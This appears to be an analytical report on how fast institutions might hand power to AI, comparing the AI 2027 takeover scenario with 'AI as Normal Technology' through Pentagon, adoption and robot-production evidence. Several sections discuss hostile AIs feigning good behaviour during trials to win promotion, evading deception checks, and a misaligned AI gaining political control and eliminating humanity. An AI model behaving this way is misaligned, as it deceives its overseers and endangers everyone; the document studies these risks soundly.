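Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an army's dependence on AI would grow through many small, sensible decisions until it was too damaging to reverse. People would lose the skills to do the work themselves, and a force that gave up AI would be weaker than its enemies. They compare AI to the power grid, which nobody could switch off without enormous harm.

The Pentagon's removal of Claude is a partial test of this. Claude was built into several systems, including Maven. On 10 September, a little over six months after the President's order, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models and that the Maven work had moved months earlier. The Pentagon missed its end-of-August target because Claude was in so many places, 정 reported in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026). By early October, the Pentagon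 had stopped using Claude, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

*Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) covers an interview in which Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the change had no operational impact. Palantir has a commercial interest in saying so. Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster. Even allowing for some salesmanship, a large army took a widely used model out of service in about seven months without any obvious disaster.

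But the Pentagon gave the work to other AIs. It hasn't tried to run Maven without any, and some of the older systems that Maven replaced may no longer be available. The case shows that an army can change suppliers, which would be enough if one company's model were misaligned and another's were not. Michael now wants several models available at once, and Hegseth's strategy calls for designs that let the Pentagon swap parts easily. Both measures would help in that case, though neither man had misalignment in mind.

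In AI 2027 such a swap would be much harder. No other American model is as good as Agent-5, so removing it would leave the US with a weaker model while China kept its best one. The best Chinese model is also misaligned. The officials who could remove Agent-5 rely on its advice, whereas those who removed Claude didn't consult it about the decision.

Removal may take private companies longer than it took the Pentagon. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They want to bar the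 models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

This prediction comes from politicians who want restrictions, and it is untested. It is plausible because thousands of companies would each have to find a replacement and rebuild their products around it, and unlike the Pentagon, they have no commander who could order them all to do it. On this evidence, broad adoption is harder to reverse than deep adoption in a single organisation. The AI 2027 takeover depends mainly on deep adoption in a few places, where the main obstacle to removing the AI would be that the people in charge didn't want to remove it.

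### Signs of restraint

The President postponed a voluntary review in May, but in September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with AI companies. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors should be in place a month before the standards.

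The accord suggests that race pressure doesn't always determine policy, even in an administration that often talks about beating China. It also applies inside the companies, where the AI 2027 takeover begins. If auditors could see how much of a company's research its AI was doing, and could report it to someone with the power to act, they might catch an AI like Agent-4 earlier. But the deadlines don't limit which roles the government gives to AI, and a company that missed them would face no obvious penalty.

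The United States and China have agreed on one narrow limit. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement didn't provide for inspections or cover the advice that AI gives to the people deciding. If a president launched missiles because an AI had reported an incoming attack, the president would still formally have made the decision.

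In November 2026 AI leaders argued publicly about how much power people should ever hand over to AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief and a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

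Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

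All three men run or help run competing companies, and they give up nothing by supporting human control in public. Their agreement does make it harder for any of them to propose openly that an AI should govern, but nobody in AI 2027 proposes that. Officials ask Agent-5 to analyse a problem, design a drone or plan a factory, and each of these counts as a task under Amodei's distinction.

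## The argument that institutions adopt AI slowly where stakes are high

The Pentagon gave most of its staff access to AI within months, but commanders took years to rely on Maven. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, that adoption will be similarly slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They exclude military AI because much of it is secret and it has its own dynamics. But if they are right about the rest of society, many of the handovers to AI in the takeover scenarios would take decades.

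"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to mean that AI will change society gradually and that people can stay in control of it. The paper also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor.

### From a new method to a changed institution

Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns it into products. Adoption and diffusion follow, and diffusion may require new laws, habits and ways of organising companies.

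Each stage of AI development and adoption has its own speed limit. An AI company can put a better model online in a day, but a law firm that wants to use it still has to find out which tasks the model does reliably, change how people work, and decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. They also had to hire and train workers differently, and they could only learn how by experimenting.

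Figures on access can make adoption look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that almost a year after ChatGPT got "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

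### Why high-stakes uses lag

Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier studied about 50 ways institutions use predictions about individuals to make decisions about them, for instance on insurance, child protection or the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most of these institutions still used simple, decades-old statistical models. None used the kind of AI behind modern chatbots. One major reason is safety, because complicated models can fail in ways that nobody thought to test.

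The software company Epic made a hospital tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly predicting a diagnosis doctors had already made.

This example also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They cite the study that exposed the problem, and its title describes the tool as "widely implemented". Many hospitals had adopted a complex model in a matter of life and death before outsiders had checked it properly.

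Regulation slows adoption too. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. Regulators can also add rules after something goes wrong, as they did when automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010.

Some delays arise because AI has to learn through practice in the real world. The program AlphaZero became better than any human at chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because they had to practise on real roads, where a company can't safely run a million trials with a bad driver. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so AI may have to learn separately in each industry, or even in each firm.

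### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which they define as its ability to change its environment. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can prevent a very capable AI from becoming a very powerful one.

People who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that it can be controlled, so they concentrate on giving AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit what AI can do, using methods from engineering and computer security. These include giving a system access only to what its task needs, shutting it off automatically when it crosses a threshold, auditing it, and making its actions reversible. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because a system that requires this tends to end up with a reviewer who approves everything without checking, or to lose out to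 a less careful competitor.

They also expect institutions to require an AI to perform reliably in less critical work long before letting it make important decisions. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so no one would ever put a system that took orders so literally in charge of anything important.

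The argument makes four claims in reply to takeover scenarios. An AI needs people to give it power. People will give it important roles only after it has done well in minor ones, which would expose a dangerous AI. Adoption in high-stakes areas will take decades, as it did with earlier technologies. The rules that slow adoption will stay in force during an AI race.

The argument that institutions will be slow to give AI power is weakest for AI companies themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks arise mainly when AI is deployed, and most of the obstacles to adoption they describe apply to customers. In the AI 2027 scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain hands its research and security to its model Agent-4 without needing a regulator's approval or a customer's trust. Real developers such as OpenAI also adopt their own models quickly.

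An AI might also take power that nobody gave it, as Sable does in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. Narayanan and Kapoor propose countering this by strengthening computer security and critical infrastructure, which would also help against human attackers. That may be good advice, but it doesn't depend on slow adoption.

### What a good record reveals

A good record shows that an AI is competent, and a trial in minor roles would weed out careless systems. The hospitals in Veld's scenario might have caught Neuro-2, the model that causes four deaths, if they had tried it on less dangerous work before letting it dispense medicine.

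Slow adoption reveals much less about an AI that behaves well in order to be promoted than about a careless one. In a hypothetical group of 100 AI systems, 70 have the goals their developers intended, 20 are careless, and 10 are hostile but patient. A few years of minor jobs expose 19 of the careless ones. The 81 that qualify for important work include all 10 hostile ones, whose share has risen from 10% to about 12%.

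The trial has still made the group safer, because 30 of the original 100 were dangerous in some way and only 11 of the remaining 81 are. But institutions will now trust these 81 with roles they would never have given the original 100, including those where a hostile AI can do the most harm.

The sepsis tool passed its tests because they included information that doctors wouldn't have in real use. Trying an AI in minor roles first has a similar flaw if the AI is patient. While its role is minor, people can switch it off, so it has a reason to behave. Developers can stage a situation in which it seems able to seize power safely, but the test only works if the AI believes the situation is real.

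Narayanan and Kapoor know this objection and call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can look inside the system, use other AIs to catch it lying, and add further defences in case one fails. These measures give overseers a real advantage over an AI about as clever as they are, but not over one as far ahead of them as Agent-5.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect an AI like Agent-5, because they think AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI. If that is true, a trial in minor roles might work well. But much of the protection would then come from the limit on capability, so someone who expects superintelligence has little reason to be reassured by a long trial.

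### An AI that can argue for its own adoption

Factory owners spent decades working out how to rearrange their factories for electric motors. A capable AI might work out such changes in weeks, and it could also write the software that connects it to old databases, train the staff and draft the safety case.

The difference from earlier technologies is smaller than it sounds, because salesmen helped customers adopt motors, and AI companies also employ people to help customers adopt their products. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide mentions OpenAI engineers who work with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised advice about pesticides.

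Good advice doesn't remove every obstacle either. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. An AI could write an excellent plan for replacing it, but people would still have to agree on the new system, pay for it and install it without closing the airports.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They point out that participants in AI persuasion experiments usually have to give up very little. In one experiment, the most they could give up was a £20 bonus, by donating it to charity. The prediction could be right without making AI 2027 less plausible, since the officials in that scenario think Agent-5 serves their interests.

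Other critics doubt that any earlier technology is a good guide to AI. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too weak a comparison, because when machines replaced muscle, people could move to work that used their brains. It isn't clear where they would go if machines replaced those too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more of their time specifying tasks for AI and controlling it, but in AI 2027, people gradually hand that work to AI as well.

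Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They argue in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that even AGI doesn't promise a truly "post-human bureaucracy". But the AI 2027 scenario doesn't depend on one, because the officials in it keep their jobs and sign what Agent-5 recommends.

The comparison with electricity is strongest for factories, hospitals and airports, where adopting AI means rebuilding something or retraining thousands of workers. A minister can start to rely on AI for advice without reorganising the ministry, so the comparison is weakest there.

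### When leaders waive the rules

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies can cut corners on safety to compete, as steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers did until regulators made them bear the cost. In self-driving cars, however, they think caution has helped companies compete. Waymo was the most careful of four American developers and became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence after a more aggressive approach, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

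They also describe social media as an industry in which this didn't work. People can usually tell who was at fault in a car crash, but even researchers disagree about the cause when social media harms people, and regulators have been slow to act. A patient AI would be even harder to regulate in this way, because it would do nothing visibly wrong until it was too late to punish anyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason for countries to race each other into unsafe AI adoption. Governments raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because a reactor accident mostly hurts the country that hurried. This is a good argument about accidents, but a takeover would also hurt countries that had been careful, so the government that hurried would suffer only part of the harm.

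In April 2025 they saw no rush to adopt AI haphazardly in response to China, and urged people who care about safety to keep up the pressure. The Pentagon has since ordered its staff to use AI every working day, though their argument makes an exception for the military. Some civilian government bodies have also adopted AI hastily, without an emergency to prompt them. They cite a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law, and the US Department of Government Efficiency, many of whose AI applications they call dubious.

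Many limits on AI are external to the AI systems, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, so an AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. A president or legislature can still lift some of them, for example by using emergency powers to remove a licensing requirement, a public consultation or a mandatory trial. But emergency powers can't supply missing data, teach staff what an AI gets wrong or connect the AI to old equipment. A waiver therefore speeds up adoption most where permission was the main obstacle, which is often the case for an AI adviser but much less often for an AI that runs a power grid.

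### What both camps agree on

In July 2025 several people from both camps attended a workshop at CSET. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, couldn't find any. Nicholas Carlini, who also took part, then drafted a joint essay with Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people behind AI 2027: Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

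Much of it depends on "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans. They all agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, with industries handing over tasks slowly as they become convinced that AI is reliable and build what they need to use it. They also agree that if anyone developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the effects would not be normal at all.

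They agree that AIs will remain misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests don't detect, and that people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned. They also agree that nobody should give current AIs autonomous control over critical systems, including data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen add that handing over important decisions might make sense once people have rigorously shown that the AI is safe.

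If tests often miss misalignment, an institution can't infer from an AI's good record that it is safe, which is a problem for the argument about promotion. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their position as "as much a prescription as a prediction", so they can still argue that institutions should limit an AI's power whatever its record, but this only helps if institutions do so.

If both camps expect slow adoption before strong AGI, slow adoption in 2026 isn't evidence for one over the other. The most important handovers in AI 2027 come after Agent-5 has become far more capable than any human adviser, and nobody has yet seen how institutions treat an AI like that.

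They all predicted that AIs would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which already looks too cautious. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that these models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

### Whether strong AGI can come out of a laboratory

The two camps still disagree about how anyone could build strong AGI. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think a company could do it largely by automating its own research. Alexander was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned this possibility. They replied in their guide that self-improving AI would still face bottlenecks outside the laboratory.

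In their joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call AGI a property of both a system and its environment. They mean that nobody can build an AI that already does every job well before it is deployed, because much of what it needs to know comes from doing the jobs. It would have to try, fail and improve in real organisations, much as self-driving cars did on real roads, and this would limit the pace of progress.

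If they are right, slow adoption would delay the technology itself, as Tadepalli also suggested. An AI like Agent-5 couldn't appear before institutions had spent years working with its predecessors. If Kokotajlo and his colleagues are right, it could appear while most institutions were still using AI only for simple tasks such as summarising meetings.

A reader of the joint essay asked whether Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to need 10,000 examples of a complicated travel booking instead of 10. A method that let AI learn any job from a few examples would badly weaken their case. In their original essay, they doubted that a single breakthrough would make this possible in every setting.

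The answer may also differ from job to job. An AI that writes code or looks for security flaws can often find out within minutes whether it has succeeded. An AI that advises a president on a trade dispute may have to wait years, and even then people will argue about whether the advice was good. So a company might automate much of its research and still not have an AI that was outstanding at politics. That would delay Agent-5's rise in Washington more than its creation, but it wouldn't necessarily stop officials from trusting an AI that gave mediocre advice very convincingly.

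Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their whole thesis may be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI automates the research that improves AI (recursive self-improvement).

### The position in November 2026

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the field was nowhere close to AI self-improvement. Their view had changed somewhat by the following year, when Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to continue improving quickly, and they plan to measure progress towards self-improvement to give people an early warning.

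They still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace of AI's effects more than the technology does. They place themselves between people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who want to protect existing institutions from change.

They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first tests, frontier agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is a reason not to read too much into OpenAI's success rates, which come from tasks that researchers chose to delegate. But agents that can't write a good paper on their own could still greatly speed up a company's research, provided people still choose the questions.

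Kapoor and colleagues want to remove some of the bottlenecks. For example, AI might find promising medicines quickly while clinical trials still take years, so they want to know how to speed up testing safely. Delays in medicine probably do little to prevent a takeover, so shortening them need not conflict with caution elsewhere. Someone who counts on slow institutions for protection still has to distinguish the delays that protect people from those that only hold back useful things.

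### What the civilian figures measure

In a set of slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan matches each stage of his account to a kind of evidence. Benchmarks measure methods, and user studies measure how much a product helps the people who use it. Surveys measure early adoption, and economic statistics show whether organisations have adapted. People often use evidence about one stage to draw conclusions about another.

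*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced an unusually realistic benchmark. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score had reached 15.8% by the middle of 2026, partly because the testers had given the models better supporting software. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

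This is very fast progress, but Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the page with the official scores, describes the index as a measure of capability. The index doesn't count how many clients have hired AI. Freelance projects also avoid most of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, since the client writes a brief, gets a file back and can reject it, and nobody has to trust the AI with lasting authority.

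Businesses' use of AI has grown much more slowly than the best score on the Remote Labor Index. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks up to 200,000 businesses whether they have recently used AI. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the share that said yes rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in late September and early October 2026. That is an increase of about two fifths, or 7 percentage points. The best score on the index rose from 2.5% to more than 16 times that level, an increase of about 39 points. The low starting score partly explains the large multiple, but not the difference in percentage points.

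Other counts of adoption from 2026 are much higher. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September, but its data come from Ramp, a business payments company whose customers may not be typical. Larger firms also use AI more, and the Census figure for all businesses counts every firm equally, whatever its size. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), Simon Willison calculated from the Census data that 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, against 23.8% of those with 20 to 49.

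Even the highest of these numbers is weak evidence of how much depends on AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

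The Census Bureau has also asked firms whether AI changed their total employment in the past six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% said it hadn't, 2.3% said it had increased employment and 2.0% said it had reduced it. Two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI, 94.6% had reported no change. Firms gave these answers before most of the improvement on the Remote Labor Index, so the results can't show how firms have responded to the latest models.

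| Measure | Result | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% of projects | November 2026 | Capability |
| Businesses paying for AI | More than half | September 2026 | Purchases, which may lead to little use |
| Businesses that recently used AI | 24.6% | September to October 2026 | Breadth of adoption |
| Executives' own use | 1.5 hours a week | Published early 2026 | Depth of adoption, roughly |
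| Firms reporting no effect on employment | 95.7% | November 2025 to February 2026 | Effects of adoption |

Kent Applied reports that in the same survey, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6% of all businesses. This doesn't necessarily contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that adoption is slowest where stakes are high, because a clinic that uses AI to send reminders counts the same as one that uses it to choose treatments. They point to a survey in which most American doctors used AI, often for jobs such as writing up dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. To test the claim, researchers would have to ask what happens when the AI and the doctor disagree.

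Surveys like these could also check AI 2027's prediction that AI will be doing a quarter of 2024's remote jobs by October 2027. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over three years. Both forecasts could come true if firms gave remote work to AI and found other jobs for the people who did it, but they would have to do this for a lot of people very quickly.

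## How fast factories and robots could be built

An AI can do remote work, advise a president or break into a computer network without new factories. To survive without people, though, it would need machines that can keep power stations running, replace worn-out chips and repair each other. How soon it could have these machines depends on how fast industry can make them.

### Why a takeover needs industry

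In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes a milestone at which a population of AIs could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. The test, as she explains in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, is whether the AIs could keep their power plants running, repair whatever broke, and eventually mine raw materials to expand if everyone died of a plague. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is plausible within five to ten years.

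In AI 2027, Agent-5 gains political control through its advice, before it has any factories. The AIs need mines, chip plants and the industries that connect them before they can kill nearly everyone, as they do in mid-2030, and carry on without people.

The AIs don't need all of today's economy, since they have no use for farms, schools or hospitals. If they also had a stock of spare chips that lasted five years, robots that could run power stations and repair data centres might be enough at first, and the AIs could use those years to learn to make chips. This would be a gamble, and the patient AIs in the story don't need to take it.

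### How fast a robot economy could double

Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a fully robotic economy run by superintelligences might copy itself in less than a year, based partly on Tesla's car factory in Shanghai. The factory's weight can be estimated from the Empire State Building, which has 2.77 million square feet of floor and weighs 365,000 tons. At the same weight per square foot, the factory's 4.5 million square feet would weigh about 590,000 tons. The true figure is probably lower, because a tower needs stronger supports. Tesla makes 750,000 cars a year there, at about two tons each, so the factory produces its own weight in cars in about five months.

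Weight is a crude measure because a car factory assembles parts that other companies make, and cars can't build another car factory. A better estimate would also count the steel mills, toolmakers, power stations and mines.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast US industries could grow together if machines did all the work and almost all output went into building more machines. It uses government tables for 2017 that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment and buildings each one holds. It finds that the industries could double their output roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. The estimate assumes AI that can do human work, but no superintelligence and no new technology.

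A simplified example shows why this is so much faster than growth today. Suppose an economy has machines and buildings worth 100, which produce goods worth 120 a year, and 20 of that has to replace what wears out. If people consume four fifths of the output, or 96, only 4 is left for expansion, and the economy grows by 4% a year. If nobody consumes anything, 100 is left and the economy doubles in a year. Investing that much today would be pointless because there would be nobody to operate the extra machines, but an economy with robots could manufacture its own workers.

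Growing production a hundredfold takes about 6.6 doublings, so each extra month of doubling time adds more than six months to the total. The fastest recent example is humanoid robots, whose production doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026).

| Doubling time | Example | Time to grow a hundredfold |
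|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Humanoid robot production, 2022–2025 | 3.3 years |
| 1 year | The robot economy in AI 2027; Binder's main estimate | 6.6 years |
| 20 months | Binder's estimate if half of output is reinvested | 11 years |
| 5 years | A hypothetical slow robot economy | 33 years |
| 20 years | The world economy today | 133 years |

Even if robot production doubled every year, it would grow too slowly for the ending of AI 2027. If the special economic zones make a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and double their output every year, they will have made roughly 30 million by mid-2030. That is more than twice the number of American manufacturing workers, so it might be enough to run power stations and chip plants. But in the story, the robot economy has filled the zones and "large parts of the ocean" by early 2030, which would require much faster growth.

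Kokotajlo and colleagues expect growth to speed up. At first, the zones can trade with the human economy, which shortens the doubling time to less than a year. Machines built later might copy themselves in weeks, as some insects do, or even spread across the oceans like algae and double twice a day.

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, separates these possibilities into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. The second is robot factories that copy themselves about once a year, and the third is nanotechnology that might copy itself in days or weeks. Nobody has built anything like the nanotechnology, but the AIs could become independent of people without it. Kokotajlo and colleagues "basically agree with" Forethought's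 short account of the subject.

### A million robots a month

The International Federation of Robotics reported in September 2026 that factories had installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before. About 5 million were in use. The million robots a month in AI 2027 would be about 20 times the 2025 rate, and would match the number in use within five months. If installations kept growing by 11% a year, they would take about 29 years to reach that rate.

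Most industrial robots are arms fixed to a factory floor, and humanoid robots are a much smaller and faster-growing business. Estimates of how many humanoids were shipped in the first half of 2026 vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives worldwide counts of 19,100 and more than 22,000, while a Chinese trade alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 worldwide, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). The highest figure, more than 40,000 from China, comes from the head of a Chinese industry body quoted in 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

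By the highest count, companies shipped about 7,000 humanoids a month, so a million a month would be about 145 times as many. To get there by the end of 2028, shipments would have to double about every four months. Recent growth was nearly that fast, as IDC's count rose by 432% in a year, doubling about every five months. Analysts have also been too cautious. *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's 2026 shipments from 28,000 to 50,000.

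Denain and Rivière warn against extending this trend. It is much easier to double from a few hundred robots than from half a million. Also, most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing, since few of the robots can do much useful work, and that demand will run out long before production reaches a million a month.

In AI 2027's slowdown ending, however, the million robots a month include self-driving vehicles and specialised factory equipment as well as humanoids. On a loose enough definition, the world has made more than a million robots a month for some time. Denain and Rivière estimate that in 2025 companies made 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones. But the AIs in the story need machines that can do most of the physical work people do, and nobody makes those in large numbers yet.

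Tesla is testing one part of AI 2027's plan by converting part of a car factory to build humanoid robots. Early in 2026 Elon Musk announced that the company would phase out two car models and use their space in Fremont, California, to build its Optimus robot. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that production had begun by October. The first line is designed to make a million robots a year, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026). Matching the 12 million a year in AI 2027 would take 12 such lines running at full speed.

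Tesla hasn't said how many Optimus robots its Fremont line makes. Musk told investors that 20,000 a week, about the rate the line is designed for, was at least a year away. Each robot has around 10,000 parts, and the scarcest one limits output. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company now expects to deliver robots to customers in late 2027 because it still has problems with the hands, durability and AI. EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* gives a similar date for large-scale production.

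Tesla converted the space in less than a year but may need another year or more to make the robots well and in large numbers. Two of its main problems are the hand and the control software, and a superintelligence could probably design better versions of both. Improving durability is harder to speed up because the surest test of whether a joint lasts three years is to use it for three years, although engineers can shorten such tests by running parts harder than normal.

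AI 2027 also assumes that by 2027 Tesla and other companies have large fleets of robots, whose experience helps the AIs design better robots. Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in its "Optimus Academy". On Musk's latest schedule, the large fleets would arrive around 2028, and his schedules have often slipped.

### The wartime comparison

American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. Output grew sixteenfold, doubling about once a year, with human managers and 1940s technology. Other industries grew faster for a while. Denain and Rivière find that American tank production more than quadrupled each year at its wartime pace. Synthetic rubber production grew at a similar rate, but took four years to build up from almost nothing.

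Individual factories could be very slow to start. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run plant near Detroit in the spring of 1941, intending to build a B-24 bomber every hour. By the end of 1942 it had finished only 56. The air force kept changing the design, which forced Ford to remake expensive tools, and many workers left because they couldn't find anywhere to live nearby. The plant reached about one bomber an hour in 1944, three years after construction began.

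AI 2027 has factories convert about five times as fast as they did in World War II. At that speed, Ford's Willow Run bomber plant would have taken about seven months, roughly as long as Agent-5's zones take to reach a million robots a month. Agent-5 would have had to eliminate four fifths of the time Willow Run actually took. It could have given Ford a stable design and taught each worker through an earpiece, but it couldn't have built thousands of houses at once, though high pay might have persuaded workers to live in tents.

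The factor of five makes a difference of about three years. Denain and Rivière suppose that by the end of 2027 companies will be making 200,000 humanoids a year. Reaching a million a month from there would take about six doublings. American fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year during the war, and at that pace humanoid production would reach a million a month at the end of 2031, or in the autumn of 2028 if it doubled five times as fast.

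Kokotajlo and colleagues call the factor of five a reasonable guess but are very uncertain about it. They mention a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time, but they take this with "a massive grain of salt". They mainly argue that a million superintelligences could talk to every worker and supplier at once. That should greatly reduce delays caused by confusion, but it doesn't help much when a supplier has run out of parts.

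Aircraft production grew sixteenfold during the war partly because the country stopped making cars for civilians and moved workers and materials into arms. The economy as a whole less than doubled between 1940 and 1944, so the war isn't a precedent for a robot economy that keeps doubling. Once Agent-5 has converted the car factories, the robot economy can keep growing that fast only if robots can replace human labour, and no wartime economy had such robots.

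### Which delays an AI could shorten

Converting a factory is among the quicker steps. According to Denain and Rivière, American companies can refit a whole car plant in 6 to 10 months. Building a new plant takes two years or more in most Western countries, but can take as little as 6 to 9 months in China. Waiving regulations might bring American construction times closer to China's, since China builds this fast without superintelligent managers.

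Parts are a bigger problem. A humanoid robot needs a precise gearbox, called a reducer, at each major joint. Current production of some types of reducer is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of them went into humanoids. Building a million humanoids a month would require 24 times as many. Denain and Rivière think production could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand suddenly rose, because making reducers doesn't require the extreme precision or clean rooms of chip making. An AI might also design robots that use fewer reducers.

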